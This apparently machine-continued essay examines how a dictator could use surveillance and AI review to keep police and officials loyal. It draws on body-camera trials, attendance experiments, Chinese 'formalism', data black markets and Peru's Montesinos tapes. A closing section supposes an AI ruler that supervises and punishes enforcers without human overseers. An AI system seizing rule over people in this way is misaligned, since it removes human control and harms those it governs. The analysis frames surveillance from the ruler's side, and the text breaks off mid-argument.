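False accusations force the ruler to offer larger privileges to keep officers honest, for two reasons. An honest officer expects to enjoy his flat for fewer years, so it is worth less to him. Honesty also protects him less, because the gap shrinks between q, his chance of dismissal if he takes bribes, and f, his chance if he refuses them. At f = 0.3, an officer who refuses every bribe still has a 30 percent chance of dismissal, compared with 50 percent if he takes them. Once f reaches q, honesty no longer reduces his risk of dismissal, so no privilege would keep him honest.

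The polygraph study's two settings show how this affects the choice of a threshold. Suppose a ruler tested everyone every year, dismissed all who failed, and wanted to deter employees from taking a bribe of 100. He would need to pay a premium of about 42 with the sensitive test and 59 with the strict one. The sensitive test allows a lower premium because it catches four times as many of the guilty, but with it he would also dismiss about 1,560 more loyal employees a year in a workforce of 10,000. It would save him money overall only if replacing an employee cost less than about 105, barely more than the bribe.

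Careful investigation could solve most of the problem. If investigators cleared nine in ten wrongly flagged officers, and still fired guilty officers half of the time, f would fall from 0.05 to 0.005 and the premium from 36 to about 23. But investigators would have to be willing to overrule the software. Critics consulted by Military Times warn of "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other information contradicts it.

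False accusations may also fall more heavily on some loyal officers than on others. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people can react to a polygraph as liars are supposed to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty. An officer from a distrusted minority could then face a much higher chance of being wrongly accused, f, than his colleagues in the same job. He would have less to gain from staying loyal, so the test could make him more likely to turn disloyal.

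### Learning from frightened people

Better software might reduce these errors, but Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it can't remove them. A model learns from past behaviour, and people under surveillance change their behaviour to avoid suspicion. They praise the leader in public, use coded language and leave their phones at home. The ruler then collects signs of loyalty that may be false, and a model trained on them learns to recognise people who are good at seeming loyal. Retraining it helps only until people adapt again.

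The people who operate a system can distort it too. In Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them reaching a protest. Under China's pandemic controls, a red code barred them from travelling. The database then recorded a health risk the officials had made up.

This argument is strongest for opinions, which take almost no effort to fake. A policeman can write in ten seconds that he admires the leader. To fake his location, he has to persuade a colleague to carry his phone, and the colleague's own phone, the door log and the camera may contradict the false location. To hide a bribe, he and the payer have to stay out of the banking system and keep quiet. Logs and payments are therefore harder to distort than opinions, and a ruler can often check one record against another without predicting anything. This is a good reply to the argument for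 shirking and much extortion, as long as the people who control the records don't tamper with them.

The reply is less convincing for defection. A program that searches logs for future defectors has to learn from past cases how people behave before they defect. In quiet years there are few cases, and the ruler knows only those he discovered. He may also count as defectors people who confessed under torture or whom a rival denounced. A program trained on the NKVD's files from 1937 would have had hundreds of thousands of examples of "enemies" and would have learned to find more people like them. Many of those "enemies" were chosen from card indexes of priests and former kulaks.

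## Whether being watched changes how police and officials behave

Even accurate monitoring is of little use to a ruler if officers ignore it or hide their misconduct better. Researchers have tested how police officers, teachers, nurses and other state employees respond to being watched, usually by choosing at random whom to monitor. Most of these field experiments took place in democracies, before AI could review recordings. The results range from no detectable change to a drop of more than half in police violence. A ruler could not predict how his own police would respond without knowing why the results differ.

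### Body cameras in Washington and Santa Catarina

One of the largest trials of police body-worn cameras, in Washington DC, found no detectable effect on how officers behaved. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, covers 2,224 officers, of whom 1,189 were randomly assigned cameras and 1,035 were not. Officers with cameras had to start recording as soon as a call came in, and they mostly complied, uploading about 665 videos each per year compared with 14 for the others. Over seven months, officers with cameras used force slightly more often, by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could have been anything from a fall of about 97 to a rise of about 245. Complaints and arrests for disorderly conduct didn't differ detectably either.

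The experiment varied who wore a camera, not how often supervisors watched the footage or how they acted on it. Officers may have stopped noticing the cameras, or they may already have been careful because bystanders could film them with phones. To check whether bystanders explained the result, Yokum and colleagues looked at the use of force at night, when fewer people film, and again found no effect.

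Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2021), in *Monitoring Technology*, found that cameras reduced police use of force by about 61 percent in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina. Over 14 weeks in 2018, 150 randomly chosen officers wore cameras and 295 did not. Officers used force in 0.69 percent of dispatches without a camera and 0.26 percent of those with one. When a camera was present, they also wrote fuller reports and recorded 69 percent more cases of domestic violence. A rough calculation from the force percentages gives only about 60 incidents in the whole comparison, and officers reported these themselves. If cameras made them report more honestly, the true reduction in force was larger than the measured one.

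Only 24 percent of dispatches with a camera present produced a recording, partly because officers did not have to record when they met nobody. Police used less force when a junior officer wore a camera, but there was no detectable drop when only a more senior officer did. Citizens would have seen a camera in either case, so the change probably came at least partly from the police and not just from calmer citizens. Junior officers may have been better with the equipment, or more worried about their careers. Career worries would fit the earlier formula for privileges, in which an officer who expects many more years of them has more to lose.

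On randomly chosen days when nobody wore a camera, officers who usually had one used force about as often as colleagues who usually didn't, although they still wrote fuller reports. Their restraint did not become a habit in 14 weeks, so a ruler who wanted the same effect would have to keep the cameras running.

Barbosa and colleagues argue that many earlier trials missed effects because officers work together. If half of all officers wear cameras and patrol in pairs, about three quarters of the pairs include at least one camera, so many officers without cameras are filmed anyway. When they reanalysed their own data by comparing officers instead of dispatches, the estimated reduction in force shrank from 61 percent to about 27 percent. When they compared days with and without cameras, it shrank to about 16 percent, which could have been chance. This may explain why some trials found no effect,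 but probably not the one in Washington. About a third of calls there involved only officers without cameras, and neither use of force nor complaints changed for officers with or without cameras after the cameras arrived.

Results elsewhere are also uneven. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, reviewed the research and found no clear or consistent effect on most police behaviour. Cameras can reduce complaints, but it is unclear whether this is because officers behave better or because citizens are less willing to complain. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department guide, rates Milwaukee's programme as ineffective. It also lists a trial in which officers with cameras filed fewer use-of-force reports. Even their colleagues without cameras drew fewer complaints than officers in districts with no cameras,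 which supports the idea that the effect spreads between colleagues.

### Less abuse and less work

An officer who worries about what a camera will show can treat people better or avoid them. Many officers avoided them in Rocinha, a large favela in Rio de Janeiro. *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers* (Magaloni, Melo and Robles, 2023) describes a year-long trial there that randomly assigned cameras to shifts, with about 470 officers taking part each month. A unit commander had predicted that cameras would stop his officers from doing their job. On shifts with cameras, stop-and-searches and similar activities fell by 39 percent. Many residents may have welcomed this, since residents had complained of slaps and pointless frisking. But responses to emergency calls also fell by 43 percent, and responses to people asking for help in the street fell by 60 percent.

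The rules required officers to record their encounters with the public, but officers left their cameras off in about half of the incidents they registered. Officers who said they had injured someone in the past year recorded less than the others. Only 30 percent of officers said that anyone frequently checked their camera use in the field. Avoiding the public was safe for officers, because without an encounter they could neither produce a damaging recording nor break the rule requiring one.

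Giving cameras to supervisors instead increased activity. Their officers became four times as likely to register an incident and used their own cameras more. Magaloni and colleagues suggest that supervisors felt obliged to supervise because they were on camera themselves. If that is right, a ruler might get more work out of a police force by watching its sergeants than by watching only its constables.

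São Paulo state intended its cameras to record officers throughout their shifts. It introduced them unit by unit, so researchers could compare units with and without cameras. FGV's *Body cameras on police uniforms* reports on one such comparison, which found a 57 percent reduction in police killings, against a raw decline of 80 percent. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do Body-worn Cameras Change Police Behavior in Brazil?* equates this estimate to 104 deaths avoided in the first 14 months. *Body Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and Piquet, 2025) later found a 51.8 percent reduction, entirely among Black people, whom the police had previously killed at a disproportionate rate. It found no evidence that officers worked less.

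This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because São Paulo did not choose the units at random, though it has the advantage that killings are much harder to leave out of the records than a shove or a slap. The special battalions also seized fewer weapons after they got cameras, so some of their officers may have become less active. Activity in São Paulo did not collapse as it did in Rio. This might be because the cameras recorded the whole shift, including any time officers spent idle, but nobody has tested that explanation directly.

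The improvement did not last. Omega Research Foundation's *Police lethality rises in São Paulo amid declining support for Body-Worn Cameras* (2025) links a new rise in police killings to weaker political and institutional support for the cameras. Other policies may have changed at the same time, but officers have less reason to fear the footage if they believe their leaders no longer care about it.

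### Software that reviews the recordings

Supervisors watch only a small fraction of body-camera footage, so officers can usually assume that nobody will see a recording unless someone complains. AI review changes this. Since 2023, researchers have tested Truleo's AI review software in several American police agencies.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials of AI software in two large agencies. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) identifies them as the police of Aurora, Colorado, and the sheriff's office of Richland County, South Carolina. In Aurora, which was under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), substandard professionalism became significantly less common. In Richland County, officers had more highly professional encounters. The agencies may have improved on different measures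 because Aurora had more bad conduct to eliminate, but the software's effect may also be less general than two successes would suggest.

The Aurora trial helps separate the effect of being scored from the effect of hearing about the score from a superior. Some officers could look up their own results, others received them from supervisors, and a control group got no feedback, according to a 2024 Denver Post article, *Report unprofessionalism declined when Colo PD used AI to review bodycams*. Incidents of profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language fell by 48 percent among officers who reviewed themselves and by 67 percent among those whose supervisors were involved. These preliminary figures compare each group with its own past, and the summary they come from gave no change for the control group, so part of both declines may have had other causes. The larger decline with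 supervisors still suggests that officers take a score more seriously when their boss has seen it.

*Improving police behavior* covers only large agencies. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a less conclusive six-month trial in two small Arizona police departments, which compared officers with and without Truleo. Officers with Truleo were more likely to earn high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one department. In the combined data, the reduction appeared only in some analyses and was sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes. Because small departments have few officers to compare, the trial could have missed a real effect or found a false one.

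In all four agencies, the researchers measured professionalism with the same software that coached the officers. An officer who reads his transcripts can learn which phrases raise his score. Some of what raises it, such as explaining a search before starting it, is good practice anyway. But the software used in Aurora ignored tone and the use of force, so an officer who explained himself politely and then hit someone could still have scored well. Henne, Gretton and Samuels-Wortley question how well such measures of professionalism reflect an officer's core duties. Aurora did not renew the $250,000 contract, and its spokesman cited inaccurate transcripts.

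### What follows from an absence

Experiments on attendance are simpler to interpret, because a teacher or nurse is either at work or not. In *Incentives Work*, Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012) studied one-teacher schools in rural Rajasthan, India. In 57 randomly chosen schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera that stamped the date and time. These teachers earned 1,000 rupees for working 20 days in a month, plus or minus 50 rupees for each day above or below 20, with a minimum of 500. Teachers in the 56 comparison schools earned 1,000 rupees regardless of attendance and were given only the usual warning that they could be dismissed for poor attendance. Teachers were absent 21 percent of the time in the schools with cameras and 42 percent in the others, and pupils in the schools with cameras did better in tests.

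Most of the improvement came from the money. A teacher who had already missed most of the month could not earn more than the minimum, so he gained nothing by coming in on the last few days. Teachers in that position tended to stay away until a new month began, although the camera recorded them the same way in both months.

The effect of monitoring can disappear when the penalties do. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes an experiment with government nurses in Rajasthan. The nurses used machines that stamped the time and date, a charity collected the records, and the health administration agreed to cut the pay of those who were absent most. Attendance rose sharply in the first months. But the nurses' superiors then excused them from work on more and more days, and they lost no pay for excused absences. After about a year and a half, the monitored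 nurses were at work no more often than the others, even though the machines recorded absences as well as before.

In Karnataka, the state government placed fingerprint readers in 140 of 322 primary health centres, chosen at random. In *The Devil Is in the Details* (2017), Dhaliwal and Hanna found that attendance rose by about 15 percent overall. The gains came from nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, while doctors attended no more often than before. The state was reluctant to enforce its leave rules because it feared discontent among the staff. Doctors were also hard to replace, so they had little reason to fear punishment. A ruler would probably have the same problem with the officers he needs most.

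Monitoring sometimes works without an automatic penalty. In Paraguay, the agriculture ministry gave phones that reported their location to some of the field agents who advise farmers. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, found that these agents became about 6 percentage points more likely to have visited a farmer in the previous week, an increase of roughly a fifth. Before handing out the phones at random, the researchers asked supervisors which agents should get them first, and the agents they named responded most. Supervisors evidently knew who would work harder if watched. That knowledge would save a ruler with few investigators a lot of effort, provided the supervisors told him the truth.

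None of these systems looked for bribes or theft. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) did, in an experiment with about 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Projects normally had a 4 percent chance of a government audit, but officials in randomly chosen villages learned before building began that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug into the roads to estimate how much material the villages had used. The share of spending that officials could not account for was about 8 percentage points lower in the audited villages, but substantial losses remained. Officials in those villages also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which auditors would have found harder to challenge.

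The auditors were certain to come, but they could still miss a theft, and officials could still escape punishment for one they found. The audit therefore did not raise the detection probability in the earlier formula from 4 to 100 percent. Likewise, even if a camera records a policeman's whole shift, his misconduct can go unnoticed or unpunished.

### Work that nobody measures

Attendance is a fairly good measure of a nurse's work, since nurses can't treat patients from home, but a poor measure of a detective's. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examine jobs in which an employer can measure some tasks but not others. If the tasks compete for a worker's time and attention, rewarding the measured ones draws effort away from the rest. Teachers paid by their pupils' test results, for example, may neglect what isn't tested. An employer may then do better to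 pay a fixed wage, even if he can measure part of the job accurately.

A small example shows how this can happen. (It is illustrative and much simpler than their model.) A policeman puts effort a into visiting households, which software can count, and effort b into questioning people properly, which it can't judge. He gets a satisfaction of 1 from each unit of either, and the ruler adds a reward r for each unit of visiting. His total effort costs him a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2. The last term is there because the more he does of one task, the more tiring the other becomes. He does best for himself by choosing

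a = (2 + 4r)/3 and b = (2 − 2r)/3.

Suppose the information he brings back is worth a × b, since he learns nothing unless he both visits and asks proper questions.

| Reward for visits, r | Visiting, a | Questioning, b | Value of information, a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

A small reward helps because it gets the policeman out of the station. At a reward of 0.5 the gain disappears, and at 1 he makes three times as many visits as with no reward but learns nothing. A ruler who looked only at the number of visits would think the most harmful scheme was the best. Soviet arrest quotas had a similar flaw, and the scores Xinjiang's app gives officials could have it too, depending on what goes into them.

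Language models could reduce this problem by assessing some of the questioning from transcripts. They would have to assess it well, because officers would start asking the kind of questions that score well. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured work and another does the rest. A ruler could strictly monitor guards and checkpoint staff, whose main duty is to be present, and rely more on trust and general privileges for detectives. He would still have the least control over the officers whose work depends most on judgement.

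The theory also explains part of what happened in Rio. Cameras there recorded an officer's encounters but not the help he failed to give, so he risked little by avoiding encounters. In Rajasthan, attendance seems not to have competed much with teaching, because a teacher who had already come to school had little else to do there.

### People who give less when controlled

Monitoring can also make people less willing to work. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in a laboratory experiment, *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One participant received 120 points and could give some to a second, who played the employer and received double the amount given. Participants gave an average of 23 points when the employer left them free to choose, but 17.5 when the employer set a minimum of 10. The minimum made selfish participants give more, but more generous ones took it as a sign of distrust and gave less.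 A minimum of 20 almost eliminated the employer's loss because it forced selfish participants to give much more.

This effect may be smaller than the original experiment suggested. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with 476 students. Some students again gave less when controlled, but usually too few did so, or they cut back too little, to make control a bad choice for the employer.

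The harm monitoring does to a ruler depends on how much goodwill he has to lose. A kapo or a policeman who works only for his flat does nothing voluntarily, so monitoring can't reduce his voluntary effort. Most East German informants served out of conviction, and close surveillance might have offended some of them. Monitored policemen may also stop doing small things that nobody ordered, such as passing on a rumour they heard off duty. The London officer who planned to keep his work laptop in a signal-blocking bag would be unlikely to volunteer such a rumour. However, students who give up a few points in a laboratory risk very little, so their resentment is unlikely to predict the behaviour of men who could go to prison.

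### From ordinary duties to repression

The findings on attendance probably carry over best. A guard who stays home instead of going to his post is like an absent nurse, and a ruler who recorded his absence and cut his pay could expect him to turn up more often. Dictators can also impose much harsher penalties than the 50 rupees that brought teachers in Rajasthan to school. But harsher penalties might not produce better work. Officers in Rocinha avoided the public when they thought their high command had singled them out for scrutiny. If monitoring software often accused people wrongly, fearful officers would have even more reason to do as little as possible.

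It is much less clear how cameras would affect violence. In the body-camera trials, a reduction in force counted as a success, and officers in Santa Catarina and São Paulo had reason to think their superiors might see it that way too. Nobody has tested cameras on officers whose superiors wanted them to beat people, and such a test would be unethical. If officers on camera do what they expect the viewer to approve of, a ruler who punished leniency could use the same cameras to make them more violent. But footage of a beating is also evidence against the officer, and he may worry about who will hold it later.

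The officers' motives differ as well. Nurses who stay at home may want rest, or time to earn money elsewhere, and a fine can outweigh that. A policeman who doesn't want to hurt his neighbours may accept a much larger loss to avoid doing so. He can also disobey without openly refusing, by arriving at the right house ten minutes late and reporting that nobody was there. His location record would show a completed visit.

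AI review has not yet produced strong results, even though it addresses a common explanation for weak ones, that nobody watches the footage. The American trials lasted about six months, and officers received scores, messages and sometimes a conversation with a supervisor. A ruler could make officers' housing depend on their scores, which would probably change behaviour more, at least until officers learned what the software missed. The experiments provide almost no evidence about what happens after that, apart from the case of the nurses in Rajasthan, who needed only their superiors' signatures to escape the system.

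## Who runs the monitoring and acts on what it finds

A policeman's superiors might help him escape punishment, much as the nurses' superiors did in Rajasthan. Software can record his misconduct, but people usually have to read the record, believe it and punish him. Those people are enforcers too, or they work for companies that the ruler has to trust.

### From an alert to an eviction

Suppose the policeman who took money to leave people off his list asks a shopkeeper for money while his body camera is running. A language model finds the request in the transcript and creates an alert. In an ordinary case like this, six people have to do their jobs before he loses his flat, and each of them could do something else instead.

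| Who handles the alert | Ignoring it | Selling it | Misusing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who maintains the software | Leaves a known fault unrepaired | Exempts a unit for money | Has the software flag a rival |
| Analyst who reads the alerts | Calls it a false alarm | Warns the policeman for a fee | Passes on only alerts about people he dislikes |
| Investigator | Closes the case | Loses the recording for a fee | Adds invented evidence |
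| The policeman's commander | Keeps a useful man | Takes a share of the bribes | Keeps the alert as a hold over him |
| Disciplinary official | Gives a warning | Charges for leniency | Punishes only members of another faction |
| Housing official | Delays the eviction | Lets him stay for a payment | Gives the flat to a relative |

The commander may be the least reliable of the six, because he needs men on duty tomorrow and sometimes needs the money they bring in. *Local Fiscal Constraints and Grassroots Stability* (Greitens 2025) reports that China's leaders are increasingly concerned about coercive and predatory law enforcement that makes up for shortfalls in local revenue. A commander whose budget depended on such money would have good reason to ignore an alert about how it was raised, though this is an inference from Greitens's account.

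Small failures at each step add up. If the software catches nine bribes in ten and each of the six people does his job 80 percent of the time, the chance of punishment is about 24 percent. With a bribe of 100 and d = 0.9, the ruler then needs a privilege premium of about 47. If AI did the work of the analyst, the investigator and the disciplinary official without error, the chance of punishment would rise to 46 percent and the premium would fall to 24. (The calculations in this section are illustrative unless a named source made them.) The risk also varies between officers. A constable without connections may face nearly the full risk while the commander's nephew faces almost none, so a premium set for the average officer won't keep the nephew honest.

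### Who guards the guardians

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), treats this as a general problem of enforcing rules. If the guards are corrupt, they need guards of their own, who also need guards, and the supply of guards is finite.

Hurwicz argues that the regress can stop in several ways. Honest people with enough power or respect to discipline others, whom he calls "intervenors", can stop it. Where officials are elected, voters can act as the top guardians by removing supervisors who tolerate corruption. Guards can also watch one another in a circle, so that the last guard answers to the first. Ambition can also motivate officials to act against corruption. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage up through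 their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting operation that helped their own careers.

A dictator can use only some of this. He has no free voters. He can invite citizens to report bribes, but the complaints reach him through the officials accused. He may find honest officials, but they may not approve of repression. In Hurwicz's account, a circle of guards who watch each other works only if being watched makes them truthful, and three guards who trust each other can divide the treasure among themselves. The dictator's best option is probably to promote officials who expose corrupt colleagues, but this also rewards officials for framing their colleagues.

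Hurwicz also mentions devices that need no human guardian, such as spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit. He thought these were perhaps the least important case. AI could make such devices more important, since a payroll program can dock an absent officer's wages without his commander's approval, although somebody still decides which absences are excused.

AI does let the ruler monitor the police with fewer people. In the earlier example of a force of 10,000, listening to every recording would have taken 7,500 people, and a corrupt listener could have protected one or two officers. With a language model, the ruler might need only ten engineers, but any one of them might be able to protect all 10,000 officers.

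That could still be a good trade for the ruler. He can know ten people personally and house their families near the palace, and paying each of them a privilege premium of 10,000 a year would cost 100,000, compared with 2.2 million for paying every policeman a premium of 222. But he would struggle to judge their work. He can't tell from the alerts on his screen whether the engineers have removed any, or whether they built the system to secretly serve someone else. He has to hire other engineers to check, and Juvenal's question applies to them too. If the software comes from a foreign company, he also depends on people he can't arrest. AI therefore seems to reduce the number of guardians a ruler must trust but increase the damage each one can do.

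### Records made to satisfy the system

Enforcers can also corrupt the monitoring data before the system raises any alert, by producing whatever records their superiors want. China's government has fought this openly for years. The Communist Party calls it "formalism", meaning going through the motions of a policy without getting anything done, and Mao Zedong complained about it in the 1930s.

Inspections encourage it, because teams from higher levels of government judge local governments by files that document each step of a policy, with meeting records and even photographs, according to The Diplomat (2025). Xi Jinping blames local leaders who chase promotion, but The Diplomat's interviews with local officials suggest that the inspections are the cause.

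Phone apps then added to the records. China Daily reported that some officials complained of having to sign in to more than ten government apps every day, upload pictures of their work and forward online content to earn points. The points determined their ranking, which counted towards their performance assessments. China Media Project (2024) adds that officials had to complete the same procedures both online and on paper, and answer constant work chats. It also reports that users of a study app, which the party's propaganda department introduced in 2019 to strengthen ideological obedience, found ways to collect the required points without studying, sometimes with their children's help. Some scores therefore did not reflect the devotion to Xi Jinping Thought that they were supposed to measure.

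Some of the demands had little to do with work. In the city of Qiqihar, officials set a target for "likes" on the city's social media posts and expected at least 10 percent of the population to take part. Hospitals and schools told their staff to document that they had clicked. South China Morning Post's *China’s anti-graft watchdog calls out local governments for ‘diseases’ of bogus businesses* cites the party's own discipline inspectors as its source for the case. According to China Daily, investigators in July 2025 also criticised Suihua, a city in the same province, where public security departments had built a complex assessment system and police officers had to submit large volumes of photos, articles and screenshots of meetings.

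In December 2023, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission issued Beijing's main response, an order against "formalism at the fingertips", *关于防治“指尖上的形式主义”的若干意见* (2023). The commission told government bodies not to build compulsory sign-ins, points rankings or counts of online time into their apps. It barred them from treating records of work as a substitute for results, and from demanding unnecessary screenshots or videos from lower levels. It also required each app to include a place for complaints about formalism. A body that really needed one of the restricted functions had to go through a strict approval process and keep the data out of published rankings.

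The commission gave itself one to two years to solve the worst problems. In December 2025, Chen wrote in China's state press that the struggle had "turned a corner in some key areas" (*Formalism eased for grassroots authorities*, 2025). A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued binding measures that repeated many of the same bans. *Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized* (Lin, 2026) lists daily sign-ins, points rankings and online time tracking among the banned functions, along with using apps for disguised inspections. The cabinet probably repeated the bans because local governments were not obeying them.

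Both sets of rules exempt security and emergency work, so a police force could probably keep its compulsory sign-ins. But the Suihua case suggests that police produce as much useless paperwork as anyone else when their assessments depend on it.

These official accounts show what kinds of records people fake or pad, but not how often, since the party chooses which cases to publicise. They still matter because they show that a government with every reason to watch its officials found that it had to limit the monitoring to get any work out of them. Some of the systems didn't run. A joint notice from 中央纪委办公厅, the general office of the party's discipline commission, and the party's anti-formalism office describes six information systems that Inner Mongolia's housing department bought for 12 million yuan, including one for supervising water supply and drainage. The department stopped using some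 as soon as they were finished, and others never worked effectively.

AI could catch the most obvious fakes, such as the same photograph submitted by five villages, but it can also write the reports. Ran Aobo, a Tsinghua University researcher whom Chen interviewed, recommends using AI to streamline officials' paperwork. If officials generate reports with a language model and their superiors read them with another, a long report no longer shows that anybody spent time on it. People can fake automatic records too. Feng reports in *Fake work attendance app for Alibaba’s office tool DingTalk lands developer* that a Chinese court sentenced a software executive to five and a half years in prison for helping tens of thousands of people fabricate attendance records in their employers' software. His customers used ordinary workplace software, and nobody has shown that police officers did the same.

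### Surveillance data for sale

A ruler who collects good records has to stop his own staff from selling them. In Russia, police officers and employees of telephone companies and banks sell records through brokers on an established black market known as *probiv*. The state helped supply this market through a 2016 law that requires telephone companies to keep records of who called whom, and from where, for three years.

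The best-known investigation to use records from this market embarrassed the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. In August 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent. That December the investigative group Bellingcat and its partners used telephone and travel records, partly bought on the market, to identify a team of FSB officers who had followed him on dozens of trips since 2017. Bellingcat wrote that such records cost as little as a few hundred euros. Navalny then telephoned one of the men, who took him for an official and discussed the operation. Russian media later reported the arrest of a St Petersburg police officer suspected of selling some of the flight records.

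Footage sorted by AI is also for sale. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, paid about 16,000 roubles (about $200 at the time) to someone advertising access to Moscow's facial-recognition cameras. She sent a photograph of herself and received a list of places where the cameras had recorded her during the previous month. Investigators later accused two police officers of involvement.

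China has a similar trade. In 2024 researchers at the American security company SpyCloud described brokers on the messaging service Telegram who sold searches of Chinese citizens' records and advertised for insiders at police agencies, banks and telephone companies. They reported that they could find personal details of senior party and military figures, and of Chinese hackers whom the United States had charged with working for their government. Brokers have reason to exaggerate their contacts, and some of what they sell comes from hacking, so it is unclear how much of the trade depends on disloyal officials.

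Software that checks database logs for unexplained searches might reduce these sales. But in the Navalny affair the arrest came after publication, too late to prevent the damage. A clerk who sells to a journalist or a foreign intelligence service can also do such damage with a single sale.

The trade is especially awkward for a ruler who watches his enforcers, because his enemies can use the records he keeps on them to learn where they live and what they have done. An FSB officer who kept his phone on so that his superiors could reach him also left a trail for Bellingcat. If enforcers come to expect exposure, they may want more privileges for the same work, and some may refuse the assignments that would look worst on a record.

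### Montesinos's tapes

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran surveillance in Peru in the 1990s as President Alberto Fujimori's secret-police chief, became almost as powerful as Fujimori. He bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and secretly filmed many of the payments. In *How to Subvert Democracy*, McMillan and Zoido (2004) used his receipts and videotapes to work out how much he paid each of them.

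| Whom he bribed | Usual payment per month | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 (a guess from incomplete records) |
| Television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the main ones | Over $3 million |

The tapes made the deals enforceable even though no court would have upheld them, because anyone who broke his word risked seeing himself on film taking the cash. Montesinos also checked that people kept their promises. He had staff transcribe the television news around the clock and measure how much time it gave to each side. In his office, 25 screens showed live pictures from hidden cameras in places such as Congress, the courts and the presidential palace.

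McMillan and Zoido attribute the difference in price mainly to how easily Montesinos could do without each person. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress and needed ten more votes, so Montesinos could choose the ten cheapest of the 69 opposition members. He needed every major television channel, because any channel he had not bought could expose him.

The same reasoning applies to alerts about misconduct. A guilty policeman has to bribe only one person if an alert reaches a single analyst. If copies go to three rival offices, any of which can report him, he has to bribe all three, and each can demand a high price. A ruler can therefore make alerts more expensive to suppress by sending them to more offices, but the data could then leak from more places.

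On 14 September 2000 the opposition congressman Fernando Olivera played one of the tapes at a press conference in Lima. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to join the president's side. How the tape left Montesinos's office is still unknown. Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly to an audience in the tens of thousands, and the other channels soon broadcast it despite his threats. When Fujimori threatened to dismiss him, Montesinos replied, "If necessary, I can set the prairie on fire", presumably referring to the rest of his tapes. McMillan and Zoido conclude that the tapes had made it impossible for Fujimori to fire him. Montesinos and Fujimori both fled the country, Fujimori resigned by fax from Japan, and more than 1,400 Peruvians in the network faced criminal charges.

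Other factors contributed besides the tapes. Many people already believed that Fujimori's re-election that May had been rigged, and Peru had an opposition in Congress and at least one television channel willing to broadcast the evidence. A ruler who controls every channel may survive worse revelations. The party documents about Xinjiang that leaked in 2019 embarrassed China's government abroad but did not bring it down.

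A ruler might try to avoid Fujimori's position by having records of his own dealings deleted from the archive. If the system monitors senior enforcers, those records will include the orders he gives them, and without them he loses his evidence against generals who exceed or ignore his orders. He could instead keep the records and hold the only key to the archive himself, but he would need technicians to tell him that no other key existed.

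### If the ruler is an AI

An AI ruler might not need human supervisors. This is an inference from Hurwicz's argument, since the most advanced device he considered was car-park spikes.

An AI ruler could read every transcript and log, decide which alerts were true and order the punishments. It would not need analysts, who might warn a policeman for a fee, or a secret-police chief, who might blackmail it with an archive that only he controlled. Juvenal's regress of guardians could end there, because the top guardian, unlike a human ruler, would have enough attention to watch everybody. But the ruler would probably consist of many copies running at once, and it would have to be sure that nobody had altered one of them or fed it false records. It would also depend on human technicians until machines could maintain data centres by themselves.

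Punishment is harder to automate than supervision because some punishments need people to carry them out. An AI ruler could stop a policeman's pay and cancel his door pass in a second, without persuading a commander. It could also strike his daughter off the school register, but a teacher would still have to turn her away. If it evicted him and he refused to leave, someone would have to remove him.

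The AI could send other policemen to evict those who refuse orders, and watch them do it. Each would have reason to comply as long as he expected the others to evict him if he refused. Suppose the force has 1,000 policemen, and a team of four takes a day to evict one man. If ten refuse orders, the others can evict them all in a day. If 900 refuse, the remaining 100 can form only 25 teams and need 36 days, even if the 900 don't resist. Robots that could make arrests would solve this problem, but an AI ruler that had them would have little reason to keep monitoring policemen.

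## Whether monitored enforcers stay loyal when the regime is in danger

In ordinary times, it is rare for nine hundred out of a thousand policemen to refuse orders. Refusal on that scale usually comes when enforcers suspect that the regime is about to fall, because a fallen regime can no longer evict them or provide them with flats. The experiments with cameras and time clocks took place under governments that nobody expected to collapse, so they provide little evidence of how monitored enforcers behave when a regime is in danger.

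### Privileges from a ruler who may not last

In the earlier formula, d measured how much an officer values next year's privileges compared with this year's, on the assumption that the ruler would still be there to provide them. Suppose instead that the regime survives each year with probability s. Next year's premium reaches the officer only if the regime lasts one more year, and the premium after that only if it lasts two, so d·s takes the place of d. He then stays honest if

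v ≥ g(1 − d·s)/(q·d·s).

The table gives the premium he needs when g = 100 and d = 0.9. (The calculations in this section are illustrative unless a named source made them.)

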